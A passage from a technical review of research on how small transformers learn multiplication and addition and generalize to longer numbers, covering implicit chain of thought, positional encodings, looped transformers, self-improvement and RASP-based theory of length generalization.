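| 3 | 1×5 + 3×0 + 3×1 + 8×5 | 48 | 1 | 49 | 9 |
| 4 | 3×5 + 3×0 + 8×1 | 23 | 4 | 27 | 7 |
| 5 | 3×5 + 8×0 | 15 | 2 | 17 | 7 |
| 6 | 8×5 | 40 | 1 | 41 | 1 |
| 7 | none | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The units digit depends on only two input digits. The total in column 3 depends on all eight, and so does column 4, through the carry it receives. Strictly, the leading digits also depend on the whole input, but a rough estimate usually gets them right, which it can't do for the middle digits. Here 8300 × 5000 = 41,500,000 gives the leading 4 and 1.

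*Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a one-layer transformer that multiplied five-digit numbers. The model always got the units digit right and got the leading digit right 91.3% of the time, but it was no better than guessing on several middle digits.

They also tried multipliers such as 70003, whose two nonzero digits are far apart. The two partial products overlap in only two columns of the answer. The network got the digits in those columns right 28.6% and 40.2% of the time, compared with at least 85% for every other digit. This suggests that the difficulty comes from adding overlapping products, not from the length of the numbers alone.

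### Training with steps that disappear

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of training the same small transformer to multiply two four-digit numbers. The network had two layers with four attention heads each, and it read and wrote every number with the units digit first. Both methods used the same 80,800 problems.

With ordinary training, which used only the questions and answers, the network got fewer than 1% of products right, although about 81% of individual digits were correct. Its accuracy stopped improving after 13 passes through the data and was no better after 60. A network with 12 layers and eight heads per layer did equally badly.

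The other method, implicit chain of thought, first trains the network on written steps, then gradually removes them. For 12 × 34, the steps would be the partial products 48 and 360, followed by their sum, 408. After each pass through the data, the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the start of the steps, until only the question and answer were left. With each deletion, the network had to do more of the calculation internally. After 13 passes, it answered all 1,000 test problems correctly without writing any steps. That result is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.3%.

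The two networks had the same architecture, so the first failed because of its training, not because it lacked the capacity to multiply. UChicago News' *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* makes this less clear by attributing the failure to an architecture that cannot store and retrieve intermediate results.

Bai and colleagues looked for the missing information in two ways. First, they changed one input digit at a time and measured the effect on the scores for each answer digit. In the successful network, the scores for the middle digits changed with every input digit they should depend on, while in the other network some of these dependencies were missing. Second, they used a linear formula to estimate the running sum $m_k$ from each network's internal activity. The estimates were much more accurate for the successful network.

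### How the successful network stores partial products

The successful network spreads its computation over several token positions. In the first layer, each attention head usually combines just two digits, one from each operand, and stores the result at the position where it was computed. In the second layer, the heads collect the results needed for the next answer digit. Bai and colleagues describe this as caching and retrieving partial products.

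To produce $d_2$, the network needs the products $a_2b_0$, $a_1b_1$ and $a_0b_2$, and the carry from the columns to the right. Earlier, at the position of $b_2$, one first-layer head combined $a_1$ with $b_1$ and another combined $a_0$ with $b_2$. The digits $a_2$ and $b_0$ were combined at another position, and the pairs that affect the carry at a third. The second-layer heads only have to attend to a few positions, each of which already contains information about one or two pairs. These links form a tree with the answer digit at the top.

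An attention head does not actually multiply the two digits. It adds their vectors with different weights,

$$\alpha A_i + (1-\alpha) B_j ,$$

where $A_i$ and $B_j$ are the head's vectors for the two digits and $\alpha$ is the share of attention on the first. The possible results are the sums of one vector from each set of ten, which mathematicians call a Minkowski sum. They form ten clusters of ten points, and each cluster is a smaller copy of the overall arrangement. A result therefore identifies the pair of digits, and later parts of the network can turn the pair into a product.

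The network also represents digits with waves, as networks trained on modular addition do. In a three-dimensional view of its last layer, the ten digits sit at the corners of a pentagonal prism. The even digits form one pentagon, in the order 0, 4, 8, 2, 6, and the odd digits form the other. Digits that differ by 5, such as 3 and 8, sit at matching corners of the two pentagons. The network that failed showed no clear pattern.

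Six Fourier terms, including a constant, fit the last layer's values for the ten digits with a median $R^2$ of 0.99 and the input vectors with a median of 0.84. Six terms would give an $R^2$ of about 0.56 even for random values, so the 0.84 is much weaker evidence than the 0.99. Bai and colleagues also report a perfect fit using every possible frequency, but any ten values can be fitted perfectly that way.

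### The order of learning and an added loss

Under ordinary training, the network learned $d_0$, $d_1$ and $d_7$ almost immediately and $d_2$ later, but it never learned $d_3$ to $d_6$. Once it had learned the easy digits, the training signal came only from the middle ones, but their loss stayed flat. Bai and colleagues conclude that the network was stuck in a local optimum, where small changes to the parameters do not reduce the loss.

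To test this, they trained the network to predict the running sum as well as the answer. They attached a linear formula to each of two heads in the second layer and added its errors to the usual loss:

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{16} \sum_{h=1}^{2} \sum_{k=0}^{7} \left(z_k^h - m_k\right)^2 ,$$

where $z_k^h$ is the estimate from head $h$ and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the extra term. With this change, the two-layer network reached 99% accuracy without ever seeing written steps. It learned the outer digits first again, but this time it also learned the middle ones, with $d_5$ last. Its attention formed a similar tree, and one head also looked at all the necessary digits at once.

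The effect of the added loss supports their diagnosis, because information about the running sum was enough for the network to learn the digits it had previously failed to learn. However, the loss requires someone who already knows the algorithm to calculate $m_k$ for every training example, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that it is specific to multiplication.

### Depth and spaces also help

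Other experiments show that networks can learn the middle digits from answers alone. Qiu and colleagues raised their networks' accuracy on five-digit products from 0% to 79.1% by adding layers, and to 99.9% by also writing the answer with the units first. Writing the units first made no difference in a one-layer network. Bai and colleagues also wrote numbers with the units first, but their 12-layer network failed on shorter products.

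One possible reason is the amount of data. Qiu and colleagues used about 320,000 training examples, four times as many as Bai and colleagues. The networks and training settings also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. But it does show that the larger network's failure applies to one training setup and is not a general limit on what larger networks can do.

The way numbers are written can affect how well a transformer learns to multiply. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained six-layer transformers on a million products of four-digit numbers, writing the highest digit first. The network trained without spaces between the digits got 1% of products right, while three networks trained with spaces, each starting from different random weights, got 89%, 80% and 78% right.

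A transformer predicts each token from the position before it. Without spaces between digits, the position that holds one answer digit also has to produce the next. A space gives the network a position with no digit of its own, where it can work out the next digit. Satariyan and colleagues suggest that this is why spaces help, but spaces also give the network more positions to compute with, and their experiment does not separate the two effects. They also trained the version without spaces only once.

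At the space before each answer digit, the network's internal activity forms a ring, and position on the ring corresponds to the size of the carry. To test whether the network uses this information, the researchers took products with a carry of 10 into column 3 and replaced the activity at that space alone with activity from a product with a carry of 5, matching the products' column totals as closely as they could. When they made the swap after the fifth of the six layers, the answer digit changed to fit the new carry in 84% of cases. Because the column totals were closely matched, the test doesn't distinguish between the space holding the carry and holding the running sum.

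These networks also learned the middle digits last. The remaining errors were mostly in columns 3 and 4 and were almost always off by one, which is consistent with a small mistake in the carry.

### Multiplication on a grid

Wei (2026) raises a more basic objection in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, arguing that distant digits have to interact only because researchers write the problem on one line and give the network a fixed number of layers. When long multiplication is written out on paper, each step involves only neighbouring digits.

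Wei's layout is a grid that contains every single-digit product. For 12 × 34 it would be:

| | 4 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 8 | 6 |
| **1** | 4 | 3 |

Each diagonal running down to the left contains one column of the multiplication: 8, then 6 and 4, then 3. Wei uses binary numbers, where every product is 0 or 1. At each step, the values outside the first column move one place down and one place to the left. In the first column, a cell with the value $v$ keeps the remainder $v \bmod 2$ and passes $\lfloor v/2 \rfloor$ to the cell below. For 3 × 3, the first column, read from the top, changes from 1, 1, 0, 0 to 1, 2, 1, 0, then to 1, 0, 2, 0, and finally to 1, 0, 0, 1, which is 9 in binary with the units first.

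A neural cellular automaton with 321 parameters learned this rule. It updates each cell from the 3 × 3 block around it and repeats the same update until the grid stops changing. Wei trained it to multiply numbers of 2 to 6 bits. It then got every test product right at lengths up to 4,096 bits, with 50 random pairs tested at each length above 16 bits. The longest products took about 4,100 steps.

This shows that a very small network can learn multiplication as a repeated local rule. The layout alone was not enough for two-layer transformers trained on the same grid. They learned to predict single steps perfectly, but when they had to repeat the steps, their accuracy fell to zero on numbers longer than those in training. Wei replies that the layout and the type of network have to be chosen together.

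The network also gets a lot of help. The grid has all the single-digit products already calculated, and training supplied the correct next state for randomly chosen stages of the calculation. Like the disappearing steps and the added loss used by Bai and colleagues, this provides intermediate results that ordinary training leaves out.

The two sides also mean different things by long-range dependency. For Bai and colleagues, it means that a middle digit depends on input digits far away in the text, which is true of any correct method. Wei does not count a dependency as long-range if the information travels from cell to cell over many steps. A transformer answering directly cannot take thousands of such steps, so the dependency is an obstacle for it, even if another kind of network can avoid it. But transformers can overcome it at a fixed length, as Qiu and colleagues reached 99.9% with the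 problem on one line and no intermediate results in training.

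## Training models to handle longer numbers

A transformer that can add numbers of a certain length almost perfectly will usually fail on numbers a few digits longer. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on sums of up to 16 digits, and accuracy dropped sharply beyond that length. Researchers have found several ways to extend the range, in one case from 30 digits to 200. Most of these methods change how the numbers appear or how the network is built, so part of the solution comes from the designer rather than from training.

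### Why longer numbers cause failures

A transformer needs a signal, called a positional encoding, that marks each token's position in the sequence. In the simplest version, the network learns a separate vector for each position. If the longest training sequence has 50 tokens, the vector for position 51 keeps its random starting value.

Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, showed that changing the positions of digits can sharply reduce a model's accuracy. ("OOD" means "out of distribution", or unlike the training data.) A one-layer transformer trained on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 got 92% of them right. When Shintani wrote the same sums with an extra zero in front of each number, as in 049 + 007 = 0056, accuracy fell to 0.08%.

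Longer numbers also make it harder to match up digits. In 147 + 255, the two digits in each column are four tokens apart, but in a 50-digit sum they are 51 tokens apart, and a network trained on shorter sums has not been trained to match digits that far apart. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained on ten-digit numbers often added digits from neighbouring columns instead of the same column in eleven-digit sums. Commercial models make a similar mistake when they misalign operands.

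The third problem is the fixed number of layers, since longer sums can have longer chains of carries.

Fixing one problem can expose another. Shintani added the zero-padded sums to the training data, which raised accuracy on them to 44%, but the network still got almost no real three-digit sums right. In a two-digit sum, the hundreds digit of the answer is always 0 or 1 and shows only whether the tens column carried. The network kept treating the hundreds digit as just a carry in three-digit sums. Extra examples aimed at this mistake raised accuracy on three-digit sums to between 2.5% and 4.5%. The network then got the upper digits right much more often, but often paired them with the wrong lower digits. Training it to produce the lower digits that go with given upper digits raised accuracy to between 54% and 70%. In a larger version, almost all the remaining errors were in the tens digit.

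Two-digit sums already contain all 200 column cases, so missing cases can't explain these failures. But each repair used examples chosen for one fault, and a larger network might fail in a different order.

### Reversed digits and index hints

Reversing the digits of each number turns 147 + 255 = 402 into 741 + 552 = 204. The network then writes the units digit first, and each new digit depends only on two operand digits and one carry. The network can work out that carry from the previous column alone, because a column carries exactly when its answer digit is smaller than the sum of its two operand digits. In the tens column of the example, the operand digits sum to 9 and the answer digit is 0, so the column carries.

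A trained network can learn to attend to the digits it needs for addition. *Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) examined a one-layer transformer in which one attention head attended to the two digits to be added, and another attended to the previous column's two operand digits and its answer digit.

Reversing the digits shortens the calculation, but the network still has to match up digits from the same column. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) introduced index hints, which label each digit with a letter for its column, so that 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1. The network can then find matching digits by their letters. During training, the letters start at a random point in a fixed sequence, so even short sums eventually use every letter.

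The same paper tested networks with index hints on 50-digit sums whose carries ran across more digits than any in training. Networks that wrote the units digit first still did well, while those that wrote the highest digit first did not generalize at all.

Zhou and colleagues combined reversed digits and index hints with a positional encoding called FIRE. It adjusts the attention that position $i$ pays to an earlier position $j$ according to the ratio

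$$\frac{\log(c(i-j)+1)}{\log(c\max(L,i)+1)},$$

where training sets the values of $c$ and $L$. The ratio stays between 0 and 1 however long the sequence is, so a longer sum doesn't push it outside that range. They also gave the tokens random, increasing position numbers from a range wider than the test would need.

After training on sums of up to 40 digits, the best of ten models got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right. Training on up to 30 digits extended the range only to 45, training on up to 20 extended it to 25, and training on up to 10 did not extend it at all. Without index hints, none of the positional encodings tested generalized to longer sums, and some models did poorly even at 40 digits. Hints double the number of tokens per number, and the number of different hint symbols limits how long the numbers can be. The experiment used 102 symbols, just enough for the 101 digits that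 the sum of two 100-digit numbers can have.

### Marking each digit's place value

A positional encoding can provide the same information as index hints without adding tokens. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) reverses the digits and counts each digit's position from the start of its own number, so all units digits share one position vector, all tens digits share another, and so on. The paper calls these vectors Abacus embeddings.

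During training, the position count starts at a random number from 1 to 100, so a 20-digit number may occupy positions 100 to 119. This trains the vectors for about 120 positions even though no training number has more than 20 digits. The networks could add numbers of up to about 120 digits, so the range of starting points largely determined the maximum length they could handle.

With Abacus embeddings, networks trained on sums of up to 20 digits reached up to 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums. On all sums longer than those in training, up to 100 digits, a standard transformer averaged 92.9% accuracy, while a version that repeated its layers and received the original input again along the way averaged 99.1%. In multiplication, the embeddings brought accuracy close to 100% on numbers of up to 15 digits, the longest in training.

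Cho and colleagues developed a similar method, position coupling, at about the same time. It gives digits in the same column of the operands and the answer the same position number. With answers reversed and operands padded with zeros to equal length, a one-layer transformer trained on up to 30 digits had a median accuracy above 95% on sums of up to 200 digits. Training on up to 10 digits was enough to reach 70 digits, and training on up to 20 to reach 135. Index hints failed completely from 70 digits on in the group's own implementation.

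From each training run, Cho and colleagues chose the version of the model with the lowest loss on a separate set of 200-digit sums, so the models tested at that length had already been selected for doing well at it. They also found that six-layer networks did slightly worse than shallower ones on long sums, possibly because the deeper networks learned shortcuts that work only at training lengths.

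They proved that a one-layer transformer with two attention heads and vectors of $d$ values can add numbers of up to

$$2^{\lfloor (d-17)/2 \rfloor} - 2$$

digits if it uses coupled positions. For $d = 37$, this is 1,022 digits. The proof constructs the parameters by hand, so it doesn't show that training would find them. Without any positional encoding, a one-layer transformer produces the same first digit for any rearrangement of the question's tokens that leaves the last one in place, and can get at most 6.2% of three-digit sums right.

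### Repeating the same layers

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers many times, so it can do more work on longer numbers without more parameters. Fan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, describe a method for binary addition that suits this design. Each pass adds every column without carrying and records the carries separately, and the next pass adds those carries one place further left. For 11 + 01 (3 + 1 in decimal):

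| Pass | Column sums | Carries to add next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 00 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | none |

The answer is 100, or 4. Each pass moves a carry by one place, so $n+1$ passes are enough for any two $n$-digit numbers.

Fan and colleagues gave the network only questions, answers and the number of passes to make, one per digit, without these intermediate results. The same block must therefore produce the answer after 18 passes for an 18-digit sum and after 19 for a 19-digit sum, which encourages it to learn a step that it can repeat. After training on binary sums of fewer than 20 digits, the network was still almost perfect on sums about 10 digits longer than any in its training range. It used neither reversed digits nor a positional encoding. Ordinary transformers with 20 times as many layers as the repeated block failed at that length.

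At test time, someone can set the number of passes, or the model can stop at the pass where its confidence is highest. After the network reached the answer, its output usually stayed the same for some passes.

In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) trained networks of this design 32 times on binary addition, using numbers with fewer than 20 digits. Runs that did equally well on short sums differed widely on longer ones. The researchers suspected that tying the number of passes exactly to the input's length made the calculation fragile, so they tried other schedules. One added or subtracted up to five passes at random. In another, the network learned a probability for each number of passes, and training favoured the numbers that led to a low loss.

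The table shows average accuracy on lengths from 20 to 60 digits, and the spread is the standard deviation of that average across runs. The "best pass" results depend on using the correct answer to choose when to stop, which is impossible in practice.

| Passes in training | Accuracy at best pass | Accuracy with the method's own stopping rule | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 34.2% | 17.8% | 7.4 |
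| Equal to length | 22.1% | 14.3% | 9.9 |
| Length, varied by up to 5 | 30.9% | 29.6% | 5.9 |
| Learned | 45.0% | 39.2% | 2.7 |

Varying the number of passes forces the network to keep its answer stable from one pass to the next, which explains why stopping a little early or late does less harm. But a stable answer can still be wrong. In sequence copying, compared with setting the number of passes equal to the length, learned stopping reduced the spread from 13.2 points to 2.7 but lowered accuracy from 68.7% to 43.2%. Even in addition, average accuracy with learned stopping stayed above 90% only up to 30 digits.

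### Training on the model's own answers

A model that can add slightly longer numbers than it has seen can produce its own training data. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, trained a transformer with 14 million parameters on 2 million sums of 1 to 16 digits, written with their digits reversed. They then had the model answer 50,000 sums of 17 digits and added its answers to the training data without checking them. They repeated this, adding one digit each round. After more than 80 rounds, the model was almost perfect at 100 digits. It used no positional encoding or index hints.

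The method depends on few errors in each round. A model trained on wrong answers makes more mistakes in the next round, and the errors can build up until accuracy collapses, which Lee and colleagues call an "error avalanche". This happened when they wrote the digits in the usual order. Many wrong answers were too short, so the researchers discarded any answer much shorter than the longest one in its batch. With this filter, a model first trained on numbers of up to 10 digits stayed above 98% accuracy up to 70 digits.

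Multiplication needed written intermediate steps and a stronger filter. Lee and colleagues trained five models with different random seeds, which determine the starting weights and other random choices, and kept only answers that at least four models agreed on. For products of five-digit and six-digit numbers, the average model was right 31% of the time, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the filter were correct. Starting from products of two five-digit numbers, the models reached perfect test scores on products of two ten-digit numbers in 19 rounds. The faster schedules for addition used test accuracy to decide how quickly to increase the length of the numbers, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that test accuracy is usually unavailable in practice.

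### Training on a longer related task

Cai and colleagues found that training a network on longer numbers in one task can help it handle longer numbers in a related task. They trained a network on reversed addition with numbers of up to 16 digits, together with two related tasks with numbers of up to 32 digits: adding each column without carrying, and marking where carries occur. In the best runs, the network could add numbers of close to 32 digits. Training on 32-digit subtraction had a similar effect.

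Seeing longer inputs was not enough by itself, since the range of addition did not grow when the extra task was to copy the first number in a sum. Transfer worked best when the two training lengths were within a factor of two. It was also stronger when the two tasks used the same attention heads, but this correlation doesn't prove that sharing heads causes the transfer.

Training on ordinary text may also help models handle longer numbers. Cai and colleagues took versions of SmolLM-360M, a small language model, from different stages of its training on text and code and trained each one to add. The later versions handled longer sums better, although none could do the task before being trained to add.

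### Differences between training runs

Many of these results depend on chance. Zhou and colleagues trained ten models on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. All ten were perfect at the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy on longer numbers varied widely. McLeish and colleagues say accuracy in that study ranged from nearly perfect at 100 digits to 0% at 90 digits.

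The order of the training data also matters. Across 15 models, one for each combination of three sets of starting weights and five data orders, results differed greatly even between models with the same starting weights. Increasing the model size from 25 million to 268 million parameters did not noticeably reduce this variation, and stronger weight decay reduced it only slightly.

Training on short sums therefore does not determine which method a network learns, and this affects how to read the published scores. The 98% from Zhou and colleagues is the best of ten runs, so it shows that training can produce a method that works at 100 digits. The 95% from Cho and colleagues is a median, so at least half of their runs produced one.

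### Random tests and structured tests

The Neural GPU, which also repeats its layers, shows how test results can make a model look better than it is. In *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, Kaiser and Sutskever (2015) trained it to add and multiply binary numbers of up to 20 bits and found no errors in tests on numbers of up to 2,000 bits. However, usually only a few of the 729 versions they trained for each task worked at that length.

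Random tests of this kind can easily miss the failures on long carries that Price and colleagues later found. Even in a sum of two random 2,000-bit numbers, the chance that any carry passes through 20 further places is about 1 in 2,000.

Price and colleagues trained 1,121 networks on decimal addition with different random seeds and tested each one on carries of increasing length. In 94% of the networks, the error rate passed 50% at a carry of 7 to 9 digits. Another 5.5% could handle carries of at least 33 digits, and the best network reached 112. They estimated from this distribution that it would take about 200 million attempts to find a network that could handle a 1,000-digit carry.

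In multiplication, a network that was almost perfect on random 100-digit numbers could multiply 2 by 2, but failed when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. One network got 38 of the 100 products of single-digit numbers wrong when the numbers were padded with zeros this way. Combining several networks fixed these errors, because different networks failed on different products, but all the networks failed on long carries.

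Transformer studies often use random numbers too. Zhou and colleagues tested 1,000 random sums at each length and found about as many errors with carries as without. This is weak evidence about long carries, because at 100 digits such a test has only about a 4% chance of including even one carry that passes through six consecutive columns whose digits add to 9. Long carries are less likely to cause errors when the digits are reversed, since the network can find each carry from the previous column. Tests with unusually long carries in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* support this.

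The problem is more serious when digits are in the usual order. A heuristic that looks only four columns ahead for each carry would still get about 99.7% of random 70-digit sums right. The 98% accuracy that Lee and colleagues report at that length could therefore come from such a heuristic.

Holding back random examples of the same length is an even weaker test. Shintani compared different ways of dividing the two-digit sums into training and test sets. A program that only looked up column cases seen in training got every sum right in a random 20% test set, but none in a test set built around carry chains.

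### What the designer supplied

| Method | Longest training numbers | Longer test and accuracy | Help from the designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index hints with FIRE (Zhou and colleagues) | 40 digits | 100 digits: over 98% in the best run | Digit order, column labels |
| Abacus embeddings (McLeish and colleagues) | 20 digits | 100 digits: up to 99% | Digit order, column numbers |
| Position coupling (Cho and colleagues) | 30 digits | 200 digits: median over 95% | Digit order, column numbers, padding |
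| Looped transformer (Fan and colleagues) | 19 bits | About 30 bits: nearly 100% | Number of passes |
| Self-improvement (Lee and colleagues) | 16 digits with correct answers | 100 digits: nearly 100% | Digit order, longer questions, schedule |
| Related tasks (Cai and colleagues) | 16 digits for addition | Up to about 32 digits in the best runs | Digit order, longer related tasks |

The largest gains come from methods that align the digits for the network. With reversed digits and column numbers, each step of a 200-digit sum involves only two neighbouring columns, and short sums already contain every case that can occur there. The network still has to learn to add a column and find its carry in the same way at every position. But Zhou and colleagues consider finding the right digits the main difficulty, and column labels or numbers largely remove it. Success at 200 digits is therefore stronger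 evidence that the format suits addition than that the network can discover the column method.

The looped transformer learned more by itself, because it had to match up the digits and work with them in the usual order. It also extended its range of number lengths much less, and repeated runs by Kuo and colleagues suggest that training often fails to find a solution that reaches even those lengths.

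Self-improvement falls between these cases. It needs no column labels, and the model generates all the training answers beyond 16 digits. But by the end the model has trained on sums of nearly 100 digits, so its score at 100 digits reflects many repeated extensions of only a few digits each. The extensions grew longer as training went on, which suggests that the model was gradually learning a more general method.

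Column numbers also require someone to know in advance which parts of the input belong together. Cho and colleagues limited their method to tasks where this structure is known, and McLeish and colleagues did not test theirs on ordinary language.

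## Which algorithms a transformer can extend to longer inputs

Column labels, reversed digits and repeated layers all make addition better suited to a transformer. Since 2023, researchers have tried to work out which tasks suit transformers in general. They mainly ask whether a task can be written as a short program in a language limited to operations that transformers perform easily.

### Short programs for transformers

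RASP is a programming language whose steps correspond to what transformer layers can do. A program can change each token separately or gather information from earlier positions that meet some condition, as attention does. RASP has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* narrowed this language to RASP-L, which allows only small whole numbers. A RASP-L program can compare two positions or move to a neighbouring one, but it can't do arithmetic with positions, such as finding the middle of the input. Position signals that allow such arithmetic on 20 tokens are unlikely to allow it on 50.

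The paper's conjecture is that a transformer will probably generalize to longer inputs if three conditions hold:

- A single transformer can solve the task at every length.
- A short RASP-L program describes the solution.
- The training data rule out every shorter program that works only on the training inputs.

The idea is that training tends to find the shortest program that fits the data. In one test, a transformer had to decide whether 20 bits were all 1. The last five bits were always 1 in training, so it could have ignored them, but it still answered correctly when one of them was 0. Searching the whole input for a 0 takes one line of RASP-L, and skipping the last five bits would take more.

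The conjecture also matched results on seven other tasks. Transformers generalized well on the four with short programs: counting, sorting, finding the most frequent token, and copying a sequence without repeated tokens. They failed on addition, copying with repeats, and parity (deciding whether the number of 1s is even). On addition and parity, they did no better than chance on inputs just five tokens longer than those in training.

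A transformer can extend copying to longer inputs more easily when no token repeats, because it can find its last output token in the input and write the one that follows. In 5 2 5 7, however, the token after 5 could be 2 or 7, so the transformer has to keep track of its position.

Matching up columns poses a similar problem in addition, and index hints reduce it to a search for matching letters. Reversing the digits simplifies the carries, and the two changes together make a short program possible. With hints but the usual digit order, a program still exists but is much longer. Networks trained on random sums in that format failed on long carries, but they generalized when the training data contained carry chains of all lengths equally often, as the third condition would suggest.

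The conjecture also fits looped transformers. Fan and colleagues showed that repeating a short RASP-L program can solve addition, although nobody knows a RASP-L program that adds without repetition.

The conjecture has two weaknesses. Failing to find a short program does not prove that none exists, and the conjecture does not predict how far a network will generalize.

### What C-RASP can count and compare

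In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) made the idea precise with a related language, C-RASP ("counting RASP"). At each position, a C-RASP program can check which token is there and count the positions so far that meet a condition. It can add, subtract and compare counts, and combine conditions with "and" and "not". In the version with positions, it can also use conditions that repeat at regular intervals, such as "this position is odd", and limit a count to nearby positions.

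The following program tests whether a string contains "ab". The columns show its results for the input b a a b.

| Step | b | a | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Count the a's at the position just before | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Is that count at least 1? | no | no | yes | yes |
| 3. Is this token b, and is step 2 true? | no | no | no | yes |
| 4. Count the positions so far where step 3 is true | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
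| 5. Is that count at least 1? | no | no | no | yes |

The program's answer is the result of step 5 at the last position, so it accepts this string. The same five steps work on strings of any length.

Other C-RASP programs can test whether a string has more a's than b's, or whether its brackets balance. Huang and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program can decide parity or find the most recent of many events. Suppose a string contains commands to turn a lamp on or off, mixed with symbols that do nothing. The lamp's final state depends on the last command, which a C-RASP program cannot pick out.

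Counting "on" and "off" commands is enough to tell whether a lamp is on if every command changes its state. After "on, off, on", there is one more "on" than "off", so a lamp that started off is now on. After "on, on, off", there is also one more "on", but the lamp is off because the second "on" changed nothing. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to prove that transformers can learn to check long plans if each action's listed effects always change something. It also extends C-RASP to C\*-RASP, which allows the number of different tokens to grow with the input.

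### The guarantee and its idealised learner

An ordinary transformer has a limited number of position vectors, so it can't accept inputs of every length. Huang and colleagues therefore defined a limit transformer, a mathematical object that nobody trains, with unlimited positions and parameters of fixed precision. Its attention score for positions $i$ and $j$ can include an extra term $\phi(j,i)$ that depends only on the positions. The theorem requires the position vectors to repeat after a fixed number of steps, and $\phi$ to depend only on the distance between the positions and be 0 beyond some fixed distance. Every C-RASP program with regular and nearby position conditions translates into a limit transformer that meets these requirements.

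The theorem describes an idealised learner. For each $n$, the learner considers transformers that accept up to $n$ tokens, have finite precision, and use positions in the same way wherever the input begins. It sees the correct output for every input of up to $n/2$ tokens. Let $U_n$ be the set of transformers that reproduce all these outputs. From this set, the learner picks a transformer $T_n$ whose complexity is at most $1/n$ above the lower limit for the whole set:

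$$\mathcal{R}(T_n) - \inf_{S \in U_n} \mathcal{R}(S) \le \frac{1}{n}.$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ measures complexity, and $\inf$ is its greatest lower bound over $U_n$. $\mathcal{R}$ adds up the numbers of layers and heads, the precision, the sizes and ranks of the weight matrices, and a penalty for attention that depends only on position. The penalty discourages accidental links between distant tokens. The learner therefore picks nearly the simplest transformer that fits the data.

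If a limit transformer of the required kind can compute the task, the complexity of $T_n$ stays bounded as $n$ grows. For every $n$ above some length $N_0$, $T_n$ is also correct on all inputs of up to $n$ tokens, which is twice the training length. This is because bounded complexity leaves only finitely many algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, and the learner rejects it once the training data include that length.

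Conversely, if the learner succeeds in this way with bounded complexity, a suitable limit transformer exists. For other tasks, the learner may still succeed at twice the training length, but only by choosing increasingly complex transformers.

### How well the theory predicts experiments

Huang and colleagues trained transformers on eight algorithmic problems and 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize. The training inputs had up to 50 tokens, and the test inputs had 101 to 150. The group found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. The transformers generalized to the longer inputs only on the 13 languages with C-RASP programs. The results on the algorithmic problems also fit the theory. The group chose training settings that worked well on inputs of up to 100 tokens, so the results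 show what training can achieve, which may be better than what a typical run achieves.

*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) replaced the search for programs with an algorithm that decides, for any regular language, whether such a program exists. In the paper's experiments, this test predicted length generalization better than earlier classifications did. For example, how well transformers generalize to longer strings differs sharply between strings built from the blocks "ab" and "bbaa" and strings built from "ab" and "aabb", a difference no earlier theory explained.

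These experiments used small transformers trained on one task, so pretraining on large amounts of text might remove the limits. Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Born a Transformer* with Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of up to 70 billion parameters. The models copied sequences of up to 50 tokens almost perfectly even when tokens repeated, a task that is hard according to the theory. They did poorly at finding the token next to the first occurrence of a repeated token, even though this task has a C-RASP program. Pretraining therefore strengthened some abilities more than others.

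When the models copied longer text, in this case meaningless paragraphs of about 500 tokens, their errors almost always began, as predicted, after a token that had more than one possible successor in the text. A GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned on inputs of up to 100 tokens, was perfect on inputs of 101 to 200 tokens for all six tasks that have C-RASP programs, but lost accuracy on all four tasks that don't.

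Digits often repeat in long numbers, so a model that loses its place when copying text may also lose it when matching the columns of a sum. This could contribute to the errors commercial models make in aligning digits, but Veitsman and colleagues did not test arithmetic.

### How long the training inputs must be

The theorem gives no value for $N_0$. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, gave the first estimates, for limit transformers with one or two layers. For any two such transformers and a long input, they construct a shorter input that preserves the proportions of tokens that matter. Each transformer gives nearly the same output on both inputs, so two transformers that agree on all short inputs must nearly agree on long ones. The required length grows with the size of the parameters and the number of different tokens. One term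 in the one-layer bound grows as the sixth power of the number of different tokens.

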